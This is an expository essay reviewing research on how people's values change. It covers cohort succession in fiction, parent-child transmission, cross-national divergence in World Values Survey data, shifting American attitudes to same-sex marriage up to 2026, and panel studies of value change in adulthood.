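If people form lasting habits of mind when young, the pattern should appear outside surveys too. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) looked for it in 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. The researchers used software to find "topics", groups of words that tend to occur in the same contexts, such as words about food or war. They tested whether an author's year of birth or a book's year of publication better predicted how prominent each topic was. They removed the first 15 percent and last 5 percent of pages to reduce the influence of publishers, who write much of a book's front and back matter.

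Year of birth was the better predictor for 54.7 percent of the variation that time explained. On a scale where 1 means that only birth year matters, a topic made up mostly of words about the Second World War scored 0.05, since writers of all ages started writing about the war when it happened. The topic of horse-drawn transport scored 0.94. Writers did change during their careers, but Underwood and colleagues found that they changed much more slowly as they aged.

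The 54.7 percent is a narrow majority of a small change over time. The supplement by Underwood and colleagues shows that for many topics, time explained less than 5 percent of the differences between individual books. Topics also aren't values, since a novelist may write about dragons because those books sell. Still, the result doesn't depend on what people tell an interviewer, and it comes from a field whose historians usually explain change as a response to recent events.

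A later test with more than 23,000 books reached a similar result. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to split the change in each topic into three parts: new authors arriving, old authors retiring, and authors changing what they write about. Turnover among authors mattered more than change within careers. Arrivals had almost twice the effect of retirements. In simulations, this difference came from the unequal lengths of authors' careers.

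### What parents pass on

Generational replacement can change a society's values only if children's values differ from their parents'. If all children adopted their parents' values exactly, and families were of similar size, the average would stay the same.

Parents and children usually resemble each other moderately, for example in their attitudes to other ethnic groups and in what they want from work. Researchers typically express this resemblance as a correlation. Suppose the correlation for tradition is 0.3 and scores are equally spread out in both generations. A mother who scores 20 points above her generation's average will have a child who scores, on average, 6 points above the average for the child's generation. The correlation does not show how the two averages compare. If the younger generation's average is 10 points lower, the child will probably score 4 points below the average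 for the mother's generation, but still be more traditional than most people their age.

Some studies find almost no resemblance between parents' and children's values. In *Personal values and involvement in problem behaviors among Bahamian early adolescents*, the few significant correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.12, and each linked one value in parents to a different value in their children. For instance, parents who cared more about self-transcendence had sons who were slightly more open to change.

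Even a clear correlation is hard to interpret. Hoellger et al. (2020) note that researchers often treat similarity between parents and children as a measure of transmission, but a mother and son may both value tradition because everyone in their town does. One solution is to compare real parent-child pairs with artificial ones, made by matching parents with other people's children. According to a summary by Omnicuris, researchers who did this with 1,055 Chinese parents and their children found that the real pairs were significantly more alike. That shows that families matter beyond the surrounding culture, though shared genes could explain some of the similarity. Children may also influence their parents. *One way or another…or both* points out that a large body of family research is cross-sectional, and a survey taken at one time cannot show who influenced whom.

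Parents may not try to pass on everything they care about. Hoellger et al. mention that parents can favour different values for their children than for themselves. Some values also seem to pass more easily than others. *Parental Values and Children's Resilience* cites research on 98 East German families in which continuity was stronger for self-transcendence than for self-enhancement.

Whether parents agree with each other also matters. *The distance between the religious values of parents and those of children* compared Israeli families in which both parents were Modern Orthodox with families in which one parent was secular. Parents passed on religious values more strongly when both were Modern Orthodox than when the father was Modern Orthodox and the mother was secular. Across all families, parents' efforts to instil religious values averaged 4.73, while children's own religious values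 averaged 4.34.

Children also have their own reasons for accepting or rejecting what their parents teach. *Intergenerational Transmission of Values* (2024), a study of 325 Italian mothers and their adolescent children, found that these reasons help explain why some pairs hold similar values and others don't. A daughter may agree with her mother about thrift because she has thought about it, or only to avoid an argument. In the second case, she may well drop the value when she leaves home, particularly if she has never had to worry about money.

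## Do societies move in the same direction, and do the changes last?

When the Cold War ended, some scholars expected trade, industry and Western media to spread Western individualism around the world. Inglehart expected a similar shift, but only where people became more secure. The political scientist Christian Welzel called these values "emancipative" because they put individual choice and tolerance above obedience to the group. Others doubted that societies would all move in one direction. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt thought each country would modernise in its own way, and the political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted growing divisions along old religious and cultural lines.

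Jackson and Medvedev tested these predictions with World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. Each country took part in at least two of the survey's seven waves between 1981 and 2022. The 40 items they used appeared in all seven waves and included both attitude questions and questions about which qualities children should learn at home.

### Measuring divergence

The items use different scales, so Jackson and Medvedev first converted every answer to a number between 0 and 1:

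rescaled answer = (answer − lowest answer) ÷ (highest answer − lowest answer)

A 4 on a scale from 1 to 10 becomes 0.33. The researchers then averaged each country's answers and calculated two measures of how far apart the countries were.

"Value variation" is the standard deviation of the countries' averages on one item in one wave, so it grows as those averages spread out. If three countries average 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on an item, the variation is 0.3. If they average 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the next wave, it is 0.4.

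"Value distinctiveness" describes one country in one wave:

distinctiveness = average, over all items, of the distance between the country's score and the global median

For example, Albania scored 0.57 on the importance of teaching children hard work when the median was 0.55, so 0.02 is one of the distances averaged for Albania.

Both measures rose. Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 items. The seven items on which they diverged most concern how much freedom individuals should have from the group: homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide, abortion and obedience in children. From the first wave to the last, variation among countries rose by 141 percent for the justifiability of homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for obedience.

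Australia and Pakistan have moved in opposite directions on obedience. In the first survey of each country, 39 percent of people in Australia and 32 percent in Pakistan named obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18 percent in Australia and 49 percent in Pakistan.

Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, the score for the justifiability of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. By continent, emancipative answers to the seven items became more common in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, and stayed about as common in Asia and Africa.

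### How strong is the evidence?

The average divergence was small. Distinctiveness rose by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period, on a scale from 0 to 1. The large percentages come from a few items, and changes in which countries were surveyed may have inflated them, since adding more varied countries increases the measured variation even if nobody's values change. Jackson and Medvedev's comparison of country pairs included 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the last.

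They checked for this by repeating the analysis with countries that had taken part in at least three, four or five waves, and distinctiveness rose in every group. They also followed a fixed set of 33 countries through three decades. These countries were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s. Variation on the seven most divergent items also rose until the fifth wave and then levelled off. So the divergence is real, but most of it happened early.

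The slowdown matters because countries may diverge temporarily while moving in the same direction at different times. If nearly every country rejects homosexuality at first, their averages are all near the bottom of the scale. The averages spread out once some countries start to accept it, and would converge again if the rest followed decades later. The data end in 2022, so they can't rule this out for homosexuality, though Pakistan's growing emphasis on obedience doesn't fit this pattern.

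Jackson and Medvedev also conclude that values have converged within regions. Their evidence is that geographical closeness became a better predictor of similar values, with its standardised effect rising from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. However, this would also happen if whole regions moved apart while the countries inside them stayed just as different from each other. The result therefore shows that neighbouring countries have become more alike relative to distant ones, but not necessarily more alike in absolute terms. Countries with similar religions also had similar values, even after accounting for wealth and location.

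### Does wealth lead everywhere to the same values?

The sociologist Robert Brym objected to Inglehart's theory because postmaterialist values had failed to spread in China and Russia despite years of economic growth, and had recently declined a little in the United States.

Inglehart's reply, *After Postmaterialism* (2016), argued that all three cases fit the theory, because it predicts a shift only where people grow up more secure than their elders did. Growing insecurity should push values the other way. Brym had put Russia's growth between 1999 and 2013 at 999 percent. Inglehart's figures show that real income per person roughly doubled in those years, after falling by 44 percent between 1989 and 1998. By 2015 it was only 10 percent above its 1989 level, and Russians had lived through rising crime, failing social services and a drop in men's life expectancy. In China, at least 30 million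 people starved to death after the Great Leap Forward, the industrial campaign that began in 1958, and many who remember that time are still alive. Inglehart agreed with Brym that most incomes in the United States had stagnated and that Americans felt more threatened.

He also noted that the theory predicts a long delay between growth and a change in values. Across countries, the share of postmaterialists correlated at about 0.65 with income per person in 1995. Its correlation with recent growth was negative, because poorer countries had been growing faster.

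This answers Brym, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since its defenders can respond to any missing change by asking critics to wait. The theory can eventually be tested, though. Chinese people born in the 1990s grew up far richer than their grandparents, so the theory implies that they should be clearly more postmaterialist and stay that way as they age.

Jackson and Medvedev's results are a more serious challenge. They tested income, inequality, globalisation, political rights and distance from the equator, and found that only income predicted how distinctive a country's values were. Richer countries were more distinctive within Europe, but not within Asia or Africa. Income per person doubled from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, yet people's views on homosexuality in the two places diverged. Inglehart could reply that many adults in Hong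 Kong had grown up when it was much poorer. Japan also supports him to some extent, because its values overall are close to those of New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands. On present evidence, wealth makes emancipative values more likely, but the size of the effect seems to depend on the society.

### Values that persist for centuries

Societies may respond differently partly because of their distant past. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that Western individualism grew out of events such as the medieval Church's rules on marriage, the Reformation and the Enlightenment, and that newly rich countries elsewhere may use their wealth to affirm their own traditions. Their data begin in 1981, so the data can't test this explanation.

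In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), the economists Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested a theory from evolutionary anthropology that populations whose ancestors lived in unstable climates should care less about tradition. If the environment hardly changes, customs that served one generation will probably serve the next, so it makes sense to follow them. A farmer whose climate matches her grandmother's can safely sow when her grandmother did. If the climate keeps shifting, the old sowing dates are a poor guide, and people do better to work things out for themselves.

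Giuliano and Nunn estimated how much average temperatures varied from one 20-year generation to the next between the years 500 and 1900, in the places where each population's ancestors had lived. People today whose ancestors lived with more of this variation say tradition is less important to them. Their societies have also kept fewer of their older practices, including customs about marriage and women's work.

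Countries with different climates differ in many other ways, so the most useful comparison is among descendants of immigrants to the United States, who live under the same laws and in the same economy. Those whose ancestors came from places with less stable climates were less likely to marry within their ancestral group or to speak its language at home. This result makes it harder to attribute the pattern to present conditions in the ancestral countries, though immigrants from different places also arrived at different times and with different amounts of money.

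A society's values may still have changed since the year 500. The study compares populations with one another, and there are no medieval surveys of how much people valued tradition. All the populations could have become less traditional while keeping roughly the same order, just as Anna, Bram and Carla all came to care more about achievement without changing their order.

Differences between populations can last even though children resemble their parents only moderately. A boy may care less about tradition than his mother and still absorb the customs of his neighbours, school and church. Individual families then vary a great deal while the community's average hardly changes. Giuliano and Nunn's result may also partly explain why countries diverge. If some populations hold on to custom more tightly than others, the same economic change will shift their values at different speeds.

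### A fast change and a partial reversal

American views of same-sex relations changed within a few decades and have recently started to change back. These views are a useful example because several organisations have tracked them closely, but they aren't typical. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, measured how fast attitudes change in two long-running American surveys and found that most attitudes are reasonably stable.

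According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022, then fell to 65 percent by May 2026. Gallup also asks whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The General Social Survey asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. The table gives the percentage of accepting answers to each question.

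| | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage should be legally valid (Gallup) | 67 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 69 | 68 | 65 |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable (Gallup) | 67 | 69 | 71 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 62 |
| Same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" (General Social Survey) | 57 | 62 | 61 | – | 55 | – | – |

Gallup (2026) gives a margin of error of 4 points for its marriage question, so the difference between two such polls has a margin of nearly 6 points. The fall in support from 71 to 65 percent is only just larger than that. But support fell three years in a row, and the other two questions also show a decline, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

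The General Social Survey has a different problem, which is that its interview methods changed. It interviewed people face to face until 2018, moved online in 2021 because of the pandemic, and since 2022 has mixed web, face-to-face and telephone interviews. NORC, which runs the survey, warns in *What's New in 2024* that apparent changes since 2021 may come from the new methods. The table's figures up to 2022 come from unweighted counts of answers to the survey's *homosex* question. The 2024 figure comes from Ghenis, who used it to check a language model's forecast. Ghenis suggests that part of the fall since 2021 may reflect the move to the web, where people may be more candid about disapproving.

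That explanation doesn't fit the timing well. Acceptance was highest in 2021, when the survey was designed for the web, and it fell by about 6 points between 2022 and 2024, although NORC used the same mix of methods in both years. The change of method does make it hard to say how much acceptance really rose between 2018 and 2021.

### Who changed?

Most of the decline was among Republicans. Gallup found that their support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent in 2026. Support among independents fell 6 points to 67 percent, and among Democrats it stayed at 87 percent. Some of the Republican drop could come from people switching parties, because Gallup questions a new sample each year, but switching can't lower national support.

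In a New York Times essay, the psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Eli Finkel dated the turning point earlier, arguing that acceptance had peaked around 2020 and then reversed sharply. UnHerd (2026) criticised this conclusion as an example of researchers overselling their results. The underlying study, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026), uses data from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers report their attitudes and take a timed sorting test. People who sort faster when "gay" is paired with "bad" than when it is paired with "good" get a higher score for implicit bias.

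Charlesworth and colleagues found that the long decline in anti-gay bias ended around the middle of 2020. From 2021 to 2024, bias rose by 9 percent on the sorting test and 10 percent in what people reported, but both changes were small in absolute terms. Reported bias is scored from −3 to +3, with 0 meaning no preference between gay and straight people. The average had fallen from 0.61 in 2007 to 0.08 in 2021, so the 10 percent rise amounts to about 0.01 points. For the volunteers as a whole, the decline is better described as having stalled than as having reversed.

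Conservatives and liberals moved in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. Conservatives' reported bias rose from 0.82 to 1.11, while liberals' moved from −0.38 to −0.45, a slightly stronger preference for gay people. This matches the gap between the parties in Gallup's polls. The volunteers chose to visit the site, so they aren't a representative sample, even though the researchers weighted the data to keep the mix of ages, education and politics constant.

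The main dispute is about young people. Among the youngest volunteers, the average moved from −0.17 to −0.01, a bigger shift than among older ones. Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights*, reply that young Americans still support gay rights and that men born after 2000 view same-sex marriage much as men born in the 1980s do. These accounts can both be right, since young volunteers became less favourable but remained more favourable than older ones. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 78 percent of people aged 18 to 34 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52 percent of those aged 55 or older.

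Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that the pandemic, economic worries and political hostility made people feel threatened, which led to prejudice. They acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. It resembles Inglehart's claim that insecurity reverses value change, but insecurity alone probably wouldn't have lowered Republicans' support by 18 points while leaving Democrats' unchanged. Cox and colleagues point instead to a growing sense that gay people had gained influence. The share of Americans who thought the country should do more for gay and lesbian equality fell from half in 2020 to 39 percent in 2025.

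A Republican who cares about tradition as much as before may answer differently once same-sex marriage has become associated with Democrats.

### What replacement can and cannot explain

Generational replacement alone could not have produced the 44-point rise in support for same-sex marriage over 26 years, which averaged 1.7 points a year. If 2 percent of adults are replaced each year, a 26-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups, as in 2026, adds only about half a point a year, or 14 of the 44 points.

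In *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia*, Downey found a similar split using a statistical model of the General Social Survey. The share of Americans who called same-sex relations wrong fell by about 46 percentage points between 1987 and 2018. The model predicts a fall of about 29 points with no differences between cohorts, and about 12 points with no effect of the times. These figures don't add up to 46 because the model isn't linear in percentage points.

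Support fell by 2 points a year between 2023 and 2026, and this fall is even harder to attribute to replacement. Replacement alone could have caused it only if everyone who died had supported same-sex marriage and every new adult had opposed it. But young people are more supportive than old people, so replacement was pushing support up. People who were adults throughout those three years must have become less supportive, by roughly 8 points if the poll figures are exact.

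*Backlash of Homophobia* (Downey, 2023) wrongly predicted that acceptance of gay and lesbian relations would rebound the next year. Gallup had just reported that the share calling such relations morally acceptable had fallen from 71 to 64 percent in a year. Downey attributed most of the drop to chance and an unusually high figure the year before. He said he would bet on a rise of at least 3 points in 2024 and wouldn't be surprised by one of 7 to 10. He reasoned that generational replacement can't reverse unless the young die and the old take their place, and that people who have become more tolerant rarely become less so. In 2024 the figure was still 64 percent, and by 2026 it was 62.

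He was probably right that 71 percent was unusually high, since the figure had been between 63 and 67 percent from 2017 to 2020. But generational replacement could not have added even one percentage point in a year. The rest of the rise he predicted depended on adults becoming more tolerant, which he estimated had also caused most of the earlier change.

Statistical forecasts failed in the same way. Charlesworth and Banaji's *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2022) found that attitudes from 2017 to 2020 had largely followed forecasts based on the previous ten years. The next forecast was that anti-gay bias would reach zero by the end of 2024, but the bias stayed at the same level.

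Gallup expects support for same-sex marriage to start growing again at some point in the coming decades, provided that young adults and later generations stay more supportive than their elders. If adults stopped changing their minds and the gap between young and old stayed as it is today, the replacement of older generations by younger ones would bring support back to 71 percent in about twelve years.

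## How much do an adult's values change, and what changes them?

American adults' attitudes to same-sex marriage have moved in both directions since 1996. Finding out whether adults' values change too requires questioning the same people for years, and until recently few researchers had done so. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer, 2019) found only 25 samples of adults who had answered questions about Schwartz's values at least twice. People who held a value more strongly than others in their sample mostly continued to do so, even through potentially life-changing events. Average changes were small and seldom matched the differences between old and young people in single surveys. Longer panel studies have since found more change, most of it before middle age.

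### Twelve years in the Netherlands

Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. They scored all of Schwartz's values except tradition. Rank-order correlations averaged 0.53 between one survey and the next, and 0.44 between the first survey and the last.

The correlation of 0.44 is probably below 1 mostly because answers were imprecise, rather than because people changed places. The correlations between neighbouring surveys were almost as low, and they were about the same whether the surveys were one year apart or three. If people's priorities were changing quickly, three years should have lowered the correlation much more than one.

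A rough correction is to treat 0.53 as the reliability of the questionnaire and apply Spearman's formula:

estimated true correlation over 12 years = 0.44 ÷ 0.53 = 0.83

This estimate assumes that nobody's relative position really changed between neighbouring surveys, that the questionnaire was equally reliable every time, and that errors in different years were unrelated. The first assumption is slightly unrealistic, since neighbouring surveys were two years apart on average. If real change builds up at a steady rate, the estimate falls to about 0.80. Either way, most people who cared more than others about a value in 2008 still did in 2020.

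Profile stability averaged 0.48 among Millennials (born 1980–92), 0.56 in Generation X (born 1965–79), 0.64 among Baby-boomers (born 1946–64) and 0.62 among people born earlier. A quarter of the sample scored below 0.47, and at least one person had almost reversed their ranking of values.

These averages overstate how consistent people are. Most people rank values in roughly the same order, so even two strangers' profiles will usually correlate. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports an average profile stability of 0.66, but only 0.45 for the part of each profile distinctive to the person.

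Average values changed most among Millennials. By the study's estimates, their rating of stimulation fell by about half a point over 12 years on a seven-point scale, and their rating of security rose by about a third of a point. Baby-boomers' rating of stimulation fell by less than 0.2 points, and the oldest generation hardly changed. Ratings of achievement and conformity stayed level in every generation.

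By 2020, when Millennials were 33 on average, they valued stimulation about as little as Generation X had in 2008, at an average age of 37, which looks like an effect of growing older. Hedonism looks more like a difference between generations, because Millennials rated it half a point higher than the oldest generation did in 2008, and no generation's rating changed over the next 12 years. The panel data can't rule out effects of events in those years, and Leijen and colleagues mention the financial crisis, terrorism and the arrival of refugees as possible reasons why security gained importance.

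The findings about the young are the least certain, because the sample included only 106 Millennials. The surveys measured stimulation and power with only one question each. Only 24 percent of the people who answered the values questions in 2008 completed all seven surveys.

### The same panel, a different answer

Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed the same panel and found few differences between cohorts. People who joined before their fifties became more concerned with other people and social rules, and less concerned with achievement and excitement. After that age, values mostly settled, although universalism kept rising among both sexes and hedonism kept rising among women.

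The two analyses disagree mainly because they treat age differently. Suppose a 21-year-old cares more about excitement than a 68-year-old, and each is the average age for their generation. Leijen and colleagues measured age as the distance from a generation's average, which is zero for both people, so their model can only attribute the gap between them to generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included each person's age on joining the panel as a separate variable, alongside ten birth cohorts, so their model could attribute the same gap to age.

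This is the identification problem again, and a better fit to the data can't solve it. Nobody in the panel answered at both 30 and 60. Smallenbroek and Stanciu adjusted for unemployment and economic growth, but those are only two of the ways the times might affect values.

The samples differed as well. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, most of whom had answered only some of the surveys. Including people with incomplete responses made the sample more representative, but the age range left out people under 25, whose values tend to change most. They also ended their study period in 2019 to exclude the pandemic.

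The two studies also defined the values slightly differently. Both teams built their scores from Rokeach's list, but Leijen and colleagues measured stimulation by "an exciting life" alone, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu added "a world of beauty". One study counted "social recognition" as power, and the other counted it as achievement.

*Human Values Across the Lifespan*, an online survey of 80,814 people by Gvirtz and colleagues, found that older people cared more about respect and less about behaving properly (described in Setionago, 2026, *How your personal values change as you age*). Both are parts of conformity, so a combined conformity score would hide these differences. The survey questioned each person once, so the differences could reflect either age or generation.

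The two Dutch analyses agree more about how individuals changed than about why age groups differ. Both found that stimulation became less important, especially to young people. Smallenbroek and Stanciu estimated that stimulation fell by an average of 0.015 standard deviations a year and universalism rose by 0.021, where a standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another. Over 11 years, stimulation would fall by about 0.17 and universalism would rise by about 0.23. Men and women changed at similar rates, and most of the differences between them were present by age 25.

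Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report that about half of the variation in value scores was within individuals, and they treat this as evidence of change. This evidence is weak because steady individual trends explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation. Much of the rest could be measurement error or passing moods.

### Longer panels and other countries

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German panels. One followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from an average age of 28 to 46. The other, drawn from a general population survey, covered 26 years, from an average age of 21 to 45. The table shows the estimated changes, divided by the standard deviation at the start so that results from the two questionnaires can be compared. The general population figures cover only people without higher education.

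| | Activists, 1999–2017 | General population, 1990–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +0.19 | +0.31 |
| Conservation | +0.38 | +0.56 |
| Openness to change | 0.00 | −0.73 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.15 | −0.73 |

A fall of 0.73 is substantial. Someone with an average concern for self-enhancement in 2016 would have ranked below roughly three-quarters of the group in 1990. Most of the change in the general population came between people's mid-twenties and mid-thirties. The activists' openness to change dipped in their thirties, then returned to its earlier level.

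The rise in conservation is harder to interpret. The general survey measured it by asking how important it is to have a happy partnership and to have children. People in their thirties may give higher ratings because they now have a partner and children, without caring any more about tradition or obedience. The activists answered questions about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and their conservation scores rose too, which suggests that the trend is at least partly real. But people who join a peace movement and then answer questionnaires for decades aren't typical Germans. In the general survey, only 22 percent of the 7,833 respondents gave answers spanning the whole 26 years.

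Young adults' values also became more stable over time in a smaller panel. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years. Rank-order correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Conservation, self-transcendence and power gained importance, achievement lost some, and openness to change stayed level. These correlations are well above the Dutch ones, even though the participants were young and the intervals longer, so the Dutch questionnaire was probably less reliable.

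Milfont, Milojev and Sibley's *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016) found that values were highly stable over three years among 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75. The exception was women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined.

Dobewall, Tormos and Vauclair (2017), in *Normative value change across the human life cycle*, followed birth cohorts through the European Social Survey in 26 countries to see whether values change with age in much the same way everywhere. Most cohorts came to put more weight on conservation and less on openness as they aged, but most of those in Northern and Western Europe did not do so in midlife. Purely biological changes should be similar everywhere, so these regional differences suggest that people's circumstances matter as well as their age.

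### Are important values more stable?

A single correlation for how stable a value is over time may hide differences between people who care about it and people who don't. For *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (2024), Lake, Bardi and colleagues asked 2,875 Australians to pick the most and least important value from each of 21 sets of five, and repeated the exercise two years later. They estimated how closely the two sets of answers agreed, depending on how important a value was to the person.

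For 17 of the 20 values, answers were more stable among people who cared more about the value. The correlation for power over resources was 0.57 overall, but 0.25 near the bottom of the scale and 0.92 near the top. A person devoted to getting rich will probably still be devoted to it two years later, while someone who cares little about money may rate it quite differently. Personality traits such as sociability did not show this pattern.

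Lake and colleagues suggest that people act more often on the values they care about, and that doing so strengthens those values. The clearest exceptions were benevolence and security, the most important values in the sample overall. People may act on these because others expect it, regardless of their own priorities.

Part of the result could come from the scoring. Scores ran from 0.25 to 4, and a value scored 1 if someone picked it as most important as often as least important. The scale therefore stretches differences between important values and squeezes differences between unimportant ones, which can by itself make the estimates higher for important values. Lake and colleagues found a similar pattern with an ordinary rating scale, but they were checking the links between neighbouring values, not stability over time. Repeating the two-year study with ordinary ratings would show how much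 of the effect is real.

### Opposed values move in opposite directions

When one value gains importance, others tend to shift with it. Bardi and colleagues measured how much each person's rating of each value changed between two surveys, then mapped which changes tended to go together. They did this for 811 pupils in and around Germany, two groups of British first-year students, and 135 Australian adults. In all four groups, the map of changes looked much like Schwartz's circle of values. People who came to care more about conformity, for example, tended to care a little more about security and less about self-direction.

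Their explanation is that someone who has come to care more about two opposed values will keep feeling torn between them until they give less weight to one. This adjustment may take time. Among the students who answered again after only three months, changes in stimulation and hedonism correlated at −0.26, even though the two values are neighbours on the circle.

The pattern is only a tendency, as the two dimensions of the circle accounted for only about a third of the variation in how people changed. Also, when scores are centred, some values must fall when others rise. But the German panels used uncentred ratings, and conservation still rose in the general population while openness fell, and self-transcendence rose while self-enhancement fell. Vecchione and colleagues also found the circular pattern over eight years.

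People whose values don't fit the circle may change more. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, found this among 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples. Inner conflict could explain this, but so could careless answering, which makes a person's values look both incoherent and changeable.

### Selection and change

If parents care more about security than childless people do, becoming a parent may have changed their values. Or people who care about security may be more likely to have children, which researchers call selection. A survey taken only after people become parents can't separate these explanations. The best evidence comes from measuring people's values before and after an event, and comparing them with similar people who didn't experience it.

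Bardi and colleagues gave their Australian adults a list of 33 life events, each scored by how disruptive it usually is, from 20 points for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People's points over two years correlated at 0.25 with the total change in their values, while age correlated at −0.15 with that change. Life events therefore accounted for about 6 percent of the differences in how much people changed. Among the individual values, only tradition changed significantly more in people with more disruptive lives, and not in a consistent direction.

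**Parenthood and family.** Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo reported in 2018 that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values. The best-controlled evidence concerns political attitudes rather than values. In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (2024), Keskintürk used four panel surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to study marriage, first parenthood, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. For each event, he compared the change in people who went through it with the change in similar people who had not, or not yet. This removes the effects of shared changes over time and of any lasting differences between the groups.

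On a scale from 0 to 1, the median effect across 40 attitudes was 0.01. Of the 240 estimates, 43 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 12, so some effects are probably real, but half of the 43 were no bigger than 0.03. Effects of marriage and parenthood on views about gender roles sometimes appeared only years later.

Having a child may still change people's values, despite these results. Keskintürk measured averages, which stay the same if one new parent becomes more conservative and another becomes equally more liberal. This possibility fits Bardi and colleagues' finding that the importance people placed on tradition changed more in disrupted lives, but in no consistent direction. However, the results count against the idea that parenthood makes people in general more conservative.

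**Work and training.** Of the six events, starting a first job had the largest effects. It shifted some attitudes to immigration by 0.08 to 0.10, usually in a conservative direction, and reduced trust in other people. The changes occurred mainly among people with little interest in politics.

A study of police trainees in England, which Smallenbroek and colleagues summarise, measured values before training and again nine months after. The results pointed to selection, meaning that people choose a job that suits their values. Trainees who already considered certain values important were also more likely to develop them further, so a job can reinforce the values that led people to choose it.

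**Education.** The British students came to value power more and benevolence less during their first year at university. The study had no comparison group, so the change could be an effect of studying, of leaving home or of being 20.

The German general survey provides better evidence. In 1990, when the respondents were about 21, those who would get a higher education at some point already rated openness to change 0.16 points higher on a four-point scale than those who wouldn't. In 2016 the gap was still 0.16. For self-transcendence, it was 0.15 both times. Some of the group were already students in 1990, so their first years at university may have affected their values. But neither gap grew over their later years of study and their careers, which suggests that much of the difference existed before university.

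**Migration.** Immigrants in Europe differ from natives mainly in giving more weight to conservation and self-enhancement. *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation* puts the standardised differences at 0.33 and 0.24, after adjusting for age, gender and education. Immigrants may have brought these priorities with them, or developed them through the insecurity of starting again in a new country. A 2011 study by Lönnqvist and two colleagues had a better design, measuring migrants' values before and after the move, and Lake and colleagues cite it among those that found value change after emigration. Even this design needs a comparison with people who stayed, because values in the home country may have been changing too.

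Nobody chose to live through the COVID-19 pandemic, so selection is less of a problem when studying its effect on values. But almost everyone went through it, which leaves no comparison group. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, by Bojanowska and colleagues, reports that two weeks into the first lockdown, Polish adults in the study gave more importance to several values, including security and caring for others. Two weeks later, those two increases had faded, but greater concern for nature and for following rules remained.

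Similarly, security became more important among Finnish students after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then returned to its earlier level, according to a study that Bardi and colleagues cite. The study compared different groups of students, so it can't show how many individuals changed.

### Experiments that try to change values

Experiments can separate selection from change, because the researcher decides at random who receives the treatment. Rokeach designed one of the first treatments. He thought people change their values when they notice that their values contradict each other or their behaviour, so he pointed out such contradictions to participants. Bardi and colleagues describe the method as successful.

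Gregory Maio and colleagues later tested the circle of values in a laboratory. When they changed how important one type of value was to people, related values moved in the same direction and opposed values moved in the opposite direction, as in the panels. Because the researchers caused the first change themselves, events in people's lives could not explain the pattern.

Other researchers have used exercises to make people care more about benevolence. These exercises may not work for other values, because Lake and colleagues found that most values become more stable as people care more about them, and benevolence is one of the few exceptions. Tradition, for example, may be much harder to change in someone who cares deeply about it.

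Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer call the experimental evidence preliminary. Participants who have just done an exercise about helping others can often guess what the researcher hopes to find, and may rate benevolence higher for that reason. Measuring their behaviour weeks later, in a setting they don't connect with the experiment, would be a stronger test.

### Do people know how much they will change?

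People seem to expect to change less in the future than they remember changing in the past. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson called this the "end of history illusion". They questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personality, values or preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers could compare, say, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern the years between 30 and 40. People remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted, and this was true of older people as well as the young.

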